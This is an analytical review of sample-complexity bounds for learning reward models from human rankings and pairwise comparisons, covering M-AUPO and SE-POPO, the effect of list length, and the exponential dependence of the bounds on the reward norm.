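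We need the reference vector v because rankings depend only on differences between answers. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate of θ. With v = 0, the coverage term for the first answer grows without limit as λ approaches 0, even though the first coordinate doesn't affect which answer is better. With v = (1, 0), the term is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

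The bound applies to a pessimistic policy, which maximizes a lower confidence limit on its expected reward. A greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, can fail even when this bound is small. For example, suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C each have a true reward of 0. The model fits a separate reward to each answer, using 1,000 comparisons of A with B and a single comparison of C with B. C wins that comparison half the time, and when it does, its estimated reward rises as far as the norm bound allows, say to 2. The greedy policy then chooses C and gets a reward of 0 instead of 1, even if the dataset contains more comparisons of A with B.

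The pessimistic policy subtracts two standard errors from each estimate. A's estimate falls from about 1 to 0.86. C's estimate has a standard error of about 3.1, so it falls from 2 to −4.2, and the policy chooses A.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a similar failure can occur at any sample size n above 1, by constructing a problem with four answers where the greedy policy's expected loss is always at least 0.1. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with high probability. They also simulated the problem 100 times at each sample size, using between 10 and 500 comparisons. The estimate converged in the Σ norm, but the greedy policy still performed poorly. The pessimistic policy's loss decreased towards zero.

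The lower confidence limit is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty that keeps InstructGPT's policy near its starting point as a practical substitute, since it discourages answers unlike those in the data. Longer lists remove the problem only if the additional answers cover the missing directions, which another sample resembling the first four won't do.

### Choosing which answers to show

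If the learner can choose the lists, it can collect the missing information instead of correcting for it afterwards. Lee and colleagues proposed the algorithm M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization) for this. In each round t, a prompt arrives at random with N candidate answers, and the algorithm selects a set S_t of 2 to K answers to be ranked. It then updates its estimate of θ by online mirror descent. After n rounds, it returns the greedy policy.

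In the version that breaks rankings into pairs, each set S gets the value

f(S) = (1/|S|) ∑ p(1 − p) ‖φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′)‖², over all pairs in S

Here p is the predicted probability that a beats a′, and the norm uses the inverse of H, the matrix of accumulated curvature. The squared norm is roughly the variance of the estimated reward difference. A pair therefore adds most to the value when its estimated reward difference has high variance and p is near 1/2.

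The algorithm starts with the pair with the highest value. It then repeatedly adds the answer that raises f most and stops when the set has K answers or every addition would lower f. If every p is 1/2, f is proportional to the sum of the answers' squared distances from their mean, which an additional answer can't reduce. In that case the set always grows to K, so the algorithm can stop early only when some comparisons look more lopsided than others.

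### What the bound shows about list length

The leading term of the bound of Lee and colleagues on the suboptimality gap is

(d/n) √(∑ 1/|S_t|), with t running from 1 to n

apart from logarithms and a polynomial factor in B. For sets of constant size K, this equals d/√(nK). Lists of eight therefore halve the bound compared with pairs, which is the same improvement as collecting four times as many pairs.

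The proof depends on one pair of answers for each prompt, the best answer and the one the policy chooses. Because of how the algorithm picks sets, f(S_t) is at least the value of that pair. The product |S_t| f(S_t) measures the information added in a round relative to what the algorithm already has. These products add up to about d over all n rounds, because repeated lists make each direction less uncertain. With sets of size K, the average value of f is therefore about d/(nK), and its square root measures the remaining uncertainty about the pair. Multiplying by √d, for the error in θ, gives d/√(nK).

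Like the upper bounds of Hajek and colleagues, this bound depends on the number of answers shown. It proves a gain per ranking but not per answer shown. The earlier guarantees for linear rewards that Lee and colleagues list for comparison don't prove even a gain per ranking. Two of them, for learners that collect rankings over time, grow as K³.

Lee and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order d/(K√n) for any method. They describe it as matching the upper bound when every set has K answers, but the two differ by a factor of √K, which is 3 for lists of nine. The lower bound is probably too low. The information in one pick is a weighted average over the available answers, but the proof replaces it with a sum over all the answers, which can overstate the information by a factor of K. For equally good answers, the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, which fits the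 upper bound.

### Full rankings or pairs

M-AUPO also has a version that uses the full ranking likelihood. The bounds for the ranking and pairwise versions have the same leading term but differ in a second term, which shrinks faster than the leading term as n grows. This second term is proportional to d²K⁴/n for the ranking version and d²/n for the pairwise version, with the same constant depending on B. The number of rounds before the leading term dominates therefore grows as K⁹ for the ranking version and as K for the pairwise version. The pairwise bound also requires K² to be at most about (4.9 + 20.8B)d. With B = 1, that allows lists of nine for any d of 4 or more.

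The pairwise version also did better in the experiments. This is consistent with the result of Zhu and colleagues that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples, because their result compares two estimators fitted to the same rankings, while each version of M-AUPO chooses its own sets. The pairwise version's selection rule can be calculated exactly, but the ranking version's rule needs an average over all the rankings that might follow, which Lee and colleagues approximated with five simulated rankings.

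For lists of five equally good answers, breaking each ranking into pairs requires only about 9% more rankings for the same accuracy in large samples. Choosing worse sets of answers to rank can easily outweigh that difference. The experiments also used one-pass updates and only 200 rounds, so the large-sample result may not apply to them. Giving both versions the same sets would separate the effect of the loss from that of the selection rule.

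### The experiments

In the synthetic experiments, Lee and colleagues used five features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate answers per prompt. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

For the real-data tests, the researchers took 5,000 prompts each from TREC-DL, a search dataset with 100 candidate answers per question, and NECTAR, which has seven. The features were the 2,048 entries of Gemma-2B's last hidden layer. A reward model built on Mistral-7B supplied the "true" rewards, which they used to generate the rankings and measure the suboptimality gap. They used only the pairwise version of M-AUPO and averaged the results over ten runs of 20,000 rounds.

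The experiments compared M-AUPO with random sets of K answers, the existing method DopeWolfe, and a method that pairs the current best answer with a random one. The table gives the suboptimality gap in the final round, rescaled for the two real datasets.

| Test | K | M-AUPO | Range of the other three methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, full likelihood | 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Synthetic, all pairs | 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 to 0.16 |
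| TREC-DL | 3 | 0.22 | 0.29 to 0.58 |
| NECTAR | 3 | 0.17 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

M-AUPO's gap shrank as K increased in all three settings. The gap also shrank for the random sets and for DopeWolfe, although DopeWolfe's theoretical guarantee gets worse with K. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the guarantee is loose. DopeWolfe treats each prompt separately, which explains much of its poor performance here. In a further test with only one prompt, it did slightly better than M-AUPO.

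These comparisons hold the number of rankings fixed, so a run with K = 5 can show 2.5 times as many answers as a run with K = 2. The experiments therefore don't establish that longer lists save reading.

M-AUPO didn't always use the full list length. With K = 7, it offered 6.98 answers on average on TREC-DL but only 4.76 on NECTAR. Lee and colleagues attribute the shorter lists to NECTAR's small number of candidates. In the synthetic test with K = 50, the pairwise version offered 22.4 answers on average.

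The pairwise version was also faster. With K = 10, it ran 200 rounds in 1.3 seconds, while the ranking version took 6.9 seconds and DopeWolfe took 331 seconds.

A simulated annotator did all the ranking in these experiments. It was just as reliable with seven answers as with two, so the results don't test whether longer lists make human judgements worse.

### How many options people can rank

Zhu and colleagues justify their focus on short lists by citing research on people's limited capacity to store and process information, going back to George Miller's 1956 work in psychology. They also cite Saaty and Ozdemir's 2003 recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options; InstructGPT's longest lists had nine. But the recommendation is a general guideline and doesn't measure how reliability changes when people rank several paragraphs of text.

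Extra annotator noise can cancel the benefit of a longer list. If the noise is s times as large, the information about equally good answers falls by a factor of s². Per answer shown, a list of four stops being better than pairs when the noise is 1.38 times as large, and a list of nine at 1.66 times. Per ranking, the limits are 1.96 and 3.51.

An engineer could test this by showing annotators the same answers in pairs and in long lists. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73.1% of the time when they see only those two. If A still ranks above B at least 65% of the time in lists of nine, the longer list gives more information per answer shown. The 65% threshold is approximate because it assumes that the answers are close in quality and that the extra noise affects every pick equally.

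The case for lengthening an already long list is weaker. Going from four answers to seven yields more information per answer shown if the noise grows by less than about 15%, but going from seven to nine does so only if the noise grows by less than about 4%.

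## Why learning bounds depend on the norm of the unknown parameter

Many guarantees for learning from rankings get exponentially worse as the norm bound B grows. With features of length at most 1, two rewards can differ by up to 2B, so a large B allows pairs in which one answer almost always wins. Comparing such a pair gives very little information about the size of the reward difference, and many proofs treat every comparison as equally uninformative.

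### Lopsided comparisons contain little information

Suppose answer A's reward is Δ higher than answer C's, so A wins with probability σ(Δ). A comparison's information about Δ is the slope of the sigmoid at that point:

σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) = 1/(2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ))

Where the curve is flat, a change in Δ hardly changes how often A wins, so it is hard to detect from the results. The table gives the slope for the largest difference that each B allows.

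| B | Largest difference, 2B | C wins once in | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 comparisons | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.4 comparisons | 0.105 |
| 3 | 6 | 404 comparisons | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,027 comparisons | 0.000045 |

If A wins 100 comparisons out of 100, A is almost certainly better, but we can't tell by how much. This result has probability 0.51 if the difference in reward is 5 and 0.995 if it is 10, so it is only about twice as likely under the larger difference. To distinguish the two values, we need to see B win some comparisons, which rarely happens in either case.

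Careless annotators make this worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. At a reward difference of 10, nearly every win for C comes from a random answer, and a comparison contains about 1,300 times less information than it would from a careful annotator. At a difference of 0, it contains only about a fifth less.

### How the worst case enters a proof

The bound of Zhu and colleagues for a fixed set of pairwise comparisons is typical. Let x be the difference between two answers' feature vectors, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the data. The curvature of the average loss is the same average with each pair weighted by its slope. The proof replaces every slope with γ, the smallest value a slope could take under any allowed parameter, so the curvature is at least γΣ at every allowed parameter.

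The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ has a loss no higher than that of the true θ. Combining this with the curvature gives

(γ/2) ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ ‖g‖ ‖θ̂ − θ‖

where g is the gradient at the true parameter and the norms are the ones that belong to Σ. The error is therefore at most 2‖g‖/γ. The gradient would be zero in unlimited data, and with n comparisons its norm is of order √(d/n). Apart from regularisation, the error is then at most

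C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/γ². This γ is a curvature constant, which other papers call κ.

The argument is pessimistic in two places. First, it gives every pair the slope of the most lopsided pair, even though most datasets also contain close pairs. With a linear reward, those close pairs provide information about the same θ. Suppose there is one feature and θ = 5. If two answers' features differ by 2, their rewards differ by 10, and comparing them adds 0.00018 to the information about θ. If the features differ by 0.48, the rewards differ by 2.4, and the comparison adds 0.0176, 97 times as much. Under this model, the comparisons that best determine the scale of θ are those in which the better answer wins about 92% of the time.

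The proof also treats the gradient's noise as if each result were a fair coin toss. The variance of a result equals the slope, which is small when A nearly always wins. If every comparison had slope γ, the squared error in large samples would be d/(γn), but the bound contains d/(γ²n), which is about 22,000 times as large when B = 5.

### Why the exponents differ between papers

In a list, a pair's information at each pick is the product of the two options' probabilities of being picked. Each weight is at least exp(−B), and the total weight of K options is at most K exp(B), so the product is at least

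exp(−2B)/(K exp(B))² = exp(−4B)/K²

For a list of two, the slope formula gives a much better limit, exp(−2B)/4. The exponent doubles for longer lists because two poor options can both be far below a third. With rewards of 1, −1 and −1, the first pick adds only 0.011 to the information about the difference between the two poor options. But the annotator usually picks the good option first, and her second pick then adds 0.25, so a proof that applies the worst case to every pick underestimates the information in the ranking.

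Hajek and colleagues bound each score by b and report a factor of e^{4b}. Zhu and colleagues bound the features by L and report e^{4LB} for full rankings. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest reward difference directly by R_max, which is 2B in the notation used here. Lee and colleagues define κ as e^{−6B}.

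| Result | Factor as printed | Value for B = 1 | Value for B = 3 | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues, pairs | 2 + e^{LB} + e^{−LB} | 5.1 | 22 | Multiplies the error |
| Zhu and colleagues, full rankings | e^{4LB} | 55 | 163,000 | Multiplies the error |
| Hajek and colleagues | e^{4b} | 55 | 163,000 | In the error bound |
| Earlier online methods, as described by Chen and colleagues | e^{R_max} | 7.4 | 403 | Multiplies the number of comparisons |
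| Lee and colleagues | 1/κ = e^{6B} | 403 | 66 million | In a second term only |

These values assume L = 1 and b = B. They can't be used to rank the methods, because a factor of 55 in the error means about 3,000 times as many comparisons, while a factor in a second term eventually stops mattering. The first row also seems too small. Reward differences can reach 2LB, so the exponent should be 2LB, which would make the factor 405 at B = 3.

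Later papers often write O(e^B) for all of these as shorthand for "exponential in B". This is not literally correct, because e^{4B} grows faster than any multiple of e^B. The exponent partly depends on conventions anyway, since measuring the features in units twice as large halves L and doubles B without changing the problem.

Rewards are measured in units of the annotator's noise, so B depends on that noise. If an annotator with B = 1 becomes five times as consistent, B rises to 5. The slope for the most lopsided pair falls from 0.105 to 0.000045, and the guarantees get far worse, even though she makes fewer mistakes.

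### Measuring rewards and choosing answers

The guarantees get worse as the annotator becomes more consistent because they cover recovering the whole parameter. Choosing a good answer, however, is easier when the differences in reward are large. The next table compares choosing the better answer in a single pair with measuring the difference in reward between the two. For choosing, it gives the number of comparisons needed for a majority vote to pick the better answer at least 95% of the time. For measuring, it gives the number needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

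| True difference | Comparisons to choose | Comparisons to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 16 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 38 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1 | 88,000 |

Choosing between two answers is hard only when their rewards are close, and then a mistake loses little reward. If the rewards differ by 0.1, a learner that can't tell which answer is better loses at most 0.1 by choosing the wrong one. Each comparison is also most informative when the rewards are close.

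This only helps if the learner compares the right answers with each other. Suppose A, C and D have rewards of 6, 5 and 0. A beats D 99.75% of the time, and C beats D 99.33% of the time. Estimating the difference between A and C with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 4,400 comparisons if annotators compare A and C only with D, but about 20 if they compare A with C directly.

### Changing which answers are compared

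Chen and colleagues design their method to address this problem in online training, where a language model keeps writing new answers for annotators to compare. Several earlier methods compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference model. As the policy improves, its answers win nearly every comparison, even when they are still well short of the best, so the reference model ends up in the same position as D.

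In the usual analysis, the error in a reward is roughly the error in the predicted win rate divided by the slope. When the second answer is much worse, this division can multiply the error by about exp(R_max). Xie and colleagues, who introduced the exploration method XPO in 2024, had suggested that this exponential dependence on R_max might be unavoidable but left the question open.

The new algorithm, SE-POPO, works in intervals:

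1. The reference model starts as the sampler, which writes the second answer in every comparison.
2. For T rounds, the current policy writes one answer, the sampler writes the other, and an annotator picks the better one. After each round, the algorithm refits the policy.
3. The resulting policy becomes the sampler for the next interval. The algorithm repeats this R_max times, rounded up.

The refitting step uses the ordinary DPO loss with an exploration bonus. The bonus is proportional to the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler. Methods such as XPO base their bonus on the predicted reward instead.

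Within one interval, Chen and colleagues measure how far the policy's win rate against the sampler falls short of the best policy's. They prove that the average shortfall is of order √(d/T), ignoring logarithms and a term that goes to zero with the KL penalty. This bound has no factor that grows with R_max, because it concerns win probabilities and doesn't require converting them into rewards.

The conversion comes next, and it is cheap when the sampler is good. Let y\* be the best answer, y the policy's answer and y′ the sampler's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

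r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max × [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

The factor is linear in R_max because the reward gap between y\* and y is at most R_max, and their win rates against y′ differ by at least 0.05 unless all three rewards are close together. Since the reward of y is at most 1 higher than that of y′, y beats y′ at most 73.1% of the time. The win rates therefore differ by at least 0.05 if y\* beats y′ more than 80% of the time. They also differ by at least 0.05 if y beats y′ less than 45% of the time. In the remaining cases, the three rewards are close together, where the sigmoid is steep.

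A poor sampler still lets the policy improve, even though it doesn't satisfy the condition. For example, on one prompt, the sampler's reward might start 6 below the best answer's, and each interval might end with a win-rate shortfall of 0.05. The best answer beats this sampler 99.75% of the time, so the new policy beats it 94.75% of the time. The new policy's reward is therefore 2.9 above the sampler's and 3.1 below the best answer's. If each new policy becomes the next sampler, the next two policies are 0.83 and 0.23 below the best answer.

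Reaching 0.23 with the original sampler would require a shortfall of 0.0006, which is 80 times smaller. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, so the interval would need over 6,000 times as many comparisons.

To get within ε of the best policy, the full algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

d R_max⁷ log(|R|/δ)/ε²

where |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. Three factors of R_max multiply the error. They come from converting win rates into rewards, from adding up failures over the intervals, and from the largest possible loss when the sampler isn't good enough. Squaring them gives R_max⁶ per interval, and there are about R_max intervals.

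With equal constants, the polynomial bound R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) for every R_max between about 1.2 and 21.5. It is an improvement only for very large reward differences. At a difference of 21.5, the worse answer wins about once in two billion comparisons. Earlier exponential bounds with larger exponents would lose their advantage over the polynomial bound at a smaller R_max.

The theorem also assumes that the win probabilities are linear in known features, whereas the linear-reward model puts a linear function inside the sigmoid. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other models by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity. For linear rewards, we would still have to check that this measure doesn't grow exponentially with R_max.

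### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three iterations on prompts from UltraFeedback, using a reward model instead of human annotators. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus.

| Measure after three iterations | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
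| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO has the best score on all three benchmarks, but most of the margins are small, and the table has no error bars. The researchers also tuned the bonus's strength on AlpacaEval, and this favors the two methods that use a bonus.

The experiments used a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem. Both answers came from the latest model, so the sampler changed at every iteration. All three methods collected comparisons in the same way, so the differences in the table come from the bonus, which was switched off in the third iteration. None of the experiments varied the size of the reward differences, so they don't test how the number of comparisons grows with R_max.

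An ablation, also with iterative DPO, gave results closer to the theory. One version took both answers from the latest policy, and the other took only the first from it and the second from the initial model. Their win rates against the initial model were 87.0% and 86.8% after two iterations, and 91.2% and 89.4% after three. This fits the idea that comparisons with a weak opponent become less useful as the policy improves, although the final gap of 1.8 points is modest.

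The average rewards are harder to use because, as printed, they contradict the paper's conclusion. The table gives −2.63 for the version with two current answers and −0.02 for the version with the initial model. The main results give −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO, so the two entries are probably swapped.

### Removing the exponential factor without changing the algorithm

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor from the leading term of their bound for M-AUPO, which chooses lists by their average uncertainty. They change only the proof. They use the worst-case slope only in the rounds where the learner is still very uncertain, and show that there can't be too many of those rounds. The argument is easiest to follow for the version that breaks rankings into pairs.

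The proof relies on a confidence bound for the estimate. For a pair of answers, let ‖x‖ be the uncertainty M-AUPO uses to choose lists, roughly the standard error of the pair's estimated reward difference. With high probability, the error in this estimated difference is at most β‖x‖, where β is of order √d, ignoring logarithms and factors of B.

A warm-up round is one in which some pair of candidate answers has ‖x‖ of at least 1/β. In every other round, the learner's estimate of each reward difference for that prompt is within 1 of the true value. Warm-up rounds can occur at any time, because an unfamiliar prompt can arrive late. The algorithm doesn't identify warm-up rounds, because only the proof uses the distinction.

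The final policy picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, so its estimated reward is at least as high as that of the truly best answer. For a prompt from a round outside the warm-up, the estimated difference between these two answers is wrong by at most 1, so the best answer can be at most 1 better. For example, if the estimates are 2.0 for A and 2.3 for C, the policy picks C, and A is at most 0.7 better. The policy's loss depends on this pair, which is always close enough for the slope to be at least 0.197, so a constant of about 5 replaces the exponential factor.

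The true slopes are unknown, so the algorithm has to choose its lists using predicted slopes. This worsens the bound by another constant factor, since changing a reward difference by 1 changes the slope by at most a factor of e. The earlier argument about list length then gives the leading term d/√(nK) for lists of constant length K.

What remains is to count the warm-up rounds. In each one, the algorithm includes the pair with the highest product of predicted slope and squared uncertainty. Showing this pair makes the learner less uncertain, so warm-up rounds must eventually stop. But here the pair may be very lopsided, and each comparison may teach very little. The number of warm-up rounds is at most

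32 e^{6B} β² d log(1 + 2n/(dλ))

where λ is the regularisation constant. A factor of e^{2B} appears because the algorithm may prefer a less uncertain pair with a steeper slope. The other e^{4B} comes from the least information that a comparison can add. The proof charges each warm-up round a loss of up to 4B. Dividing the total by n gives a second term of order d²/(κn), apart from logarithms and powers of B. The full-ranking version has an additional K⁴.

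The exponent in the pairwise version seems larger than necessary. The proof uses e^{−4B}/4 as a lower bound on the slope, but for two answers the slope is never below e^{−2B}/4. With this tighter bound, the count would contain e^{4B} instead of e^{6B}.

### A real limitation or a loose proof

Chen and colleagues call the exponential dependence a real limitation of existing algorithms, whereas Lee and colleagues call it an artefact of loose analysis. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on results about different ways of choosing comparisons.

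For some ways of collecting data, the dependence is unavoidable. If annotators compare A and C only with D, the information about the difference between A and C shrinks exponentially as D's reward falls, and no better proof or estimator can make up for the missing information. A fixed dataset can have the same problem. Its owner can't add better comparisons, but can calculate standard errors from the actual curvature of the log-likelihood on its data instead of the worst-case curvature.

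Chen and colleagues don't prove that the exponential factor is unavoidable for the algorithms they criticise. They support the claim with the division by the slope and with the ablation, but they give no lower bound for XPO or any other existing method. Their theorem shows that a learner can avoid the factor by updating its sampler, though the bound then includes the seventh power and relies on the assumption about win probabilities. It doesn't show that updating the sampler is necessary.

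Lee and colleagues prove that the leading term needs no exponential factor when the learner can choose the most informative pair. An algorithm that always takes one answer from the reference model doesn't choose pairs this way, so the count of warm-up rounds wouldn't apply to it.

They say that most existing algorithms could use the same technique unchanged. Their worked example has a new selection rule, however. In that example, the learner is charged in every round for the gap between the best answer and the best one it offered. It starts each list with the answer that currently looks best, then adds answers whose difference from it is uncertain. The total loss is of order

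d √(∑ 1/|S_t|) + d²/κ

where |S_t| is the length of the list in round t. The exponential factor again appears only in a term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, apart from logarithms.

There is a precedent in logistic bandits, where the learner shows one item at a time and gets a yes or a no. Lee and colleagues credit Faury and colleagues (2020) with the first algorithm for this setting whose bound had no explicit dependence on 1/κ. Abeille and colleagues later improved the dependence and proved a matching lower bound. For comparisons, Di, He and Gu also removed 1/κ from the leading term, but their method needs to know κ in advance. Lee and colleagues consider both this requirement and the special sampling in SE-POPO often impractical.

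### How large the remaining term is

With enough rankings, the second term becomes negligible. For lists of constant length K, the two terms are equal when n = d²Ke^{12B} in the pairwise version and n = d²K⁹e^{12B} in the full-ranking version. The table gives these values of n for d = 10 and K = 2, ignoring constants, logarithms and powers of B. It also gives the value of n at which the pairwise version's second term falls to 0.1.

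| B | Second term falls to 0.1, pairwise version | Terms are equal, pairwise version | Terms are equal, full-ranking version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400,000 | 33 million | 8.3 billion |
| 2 | 160 million | 5.3 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 66 billion | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |

InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. With that many prompts, the second term of the bound would be larger than the first even for B = 1, so the bound's main conclusion about list length applies only to far larger datasets.

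The last two columns also show how loose the bounds are. With K = 2, a ranking is a single comparison, so the two versions of M-AUPO use the same loss and choose the same pairs. The figures of 33 million and 8.3 billion therefore apply to the same procedure, and the factor of 256 between them comes entirely from the proofs. Using e^{4B} in the pairwise version would reduce the 33 million to about 600,000, and the 400,000 in the second column to about 55,000.

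M-AUPO's suboptimality gap in experiments was also far smaller than the second term. In the synthetic test, where B was 1, the second term is about 50, but the gap can't exceed 2. The pairwise version's measured gap was 0.02. However, the tests used randomly drawn parameters, and a worst-case bound also has to cover problems designed to be difficult.

The lower bound of order d/(K√n) from Lee and colleagues doesn't settle whether the second term is necessary, because its proof uses parameters whose norm is d/(K√(8n)), which shrinks as the number of rankings grows. With d = 10, K = 2 and n = 10,000, the norm is 0.018. At that norm, all the answers are almost equally good, and every comparison has a slope close to 0.25. Proving that an exponential term is unavoidable would require a problem with large reward differences in which any learner wastes many rounds.

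With a single prompt and a few candidate answers, the number of comparisons a learner needs doesn't grow with B. The learner could run a knockout tournament between N answers, with N − 1 contests, and repeat each comparison often enough to detect a small difference in reward. Larger differences take fewer repeats to detect. With many prompts, a separate tournament for each would take too many comparisons, so the learner has to use what it learned about θ from other prompts. Some of the comparisons on those prompts may be lopsided, and then the worst-case slope matters again.
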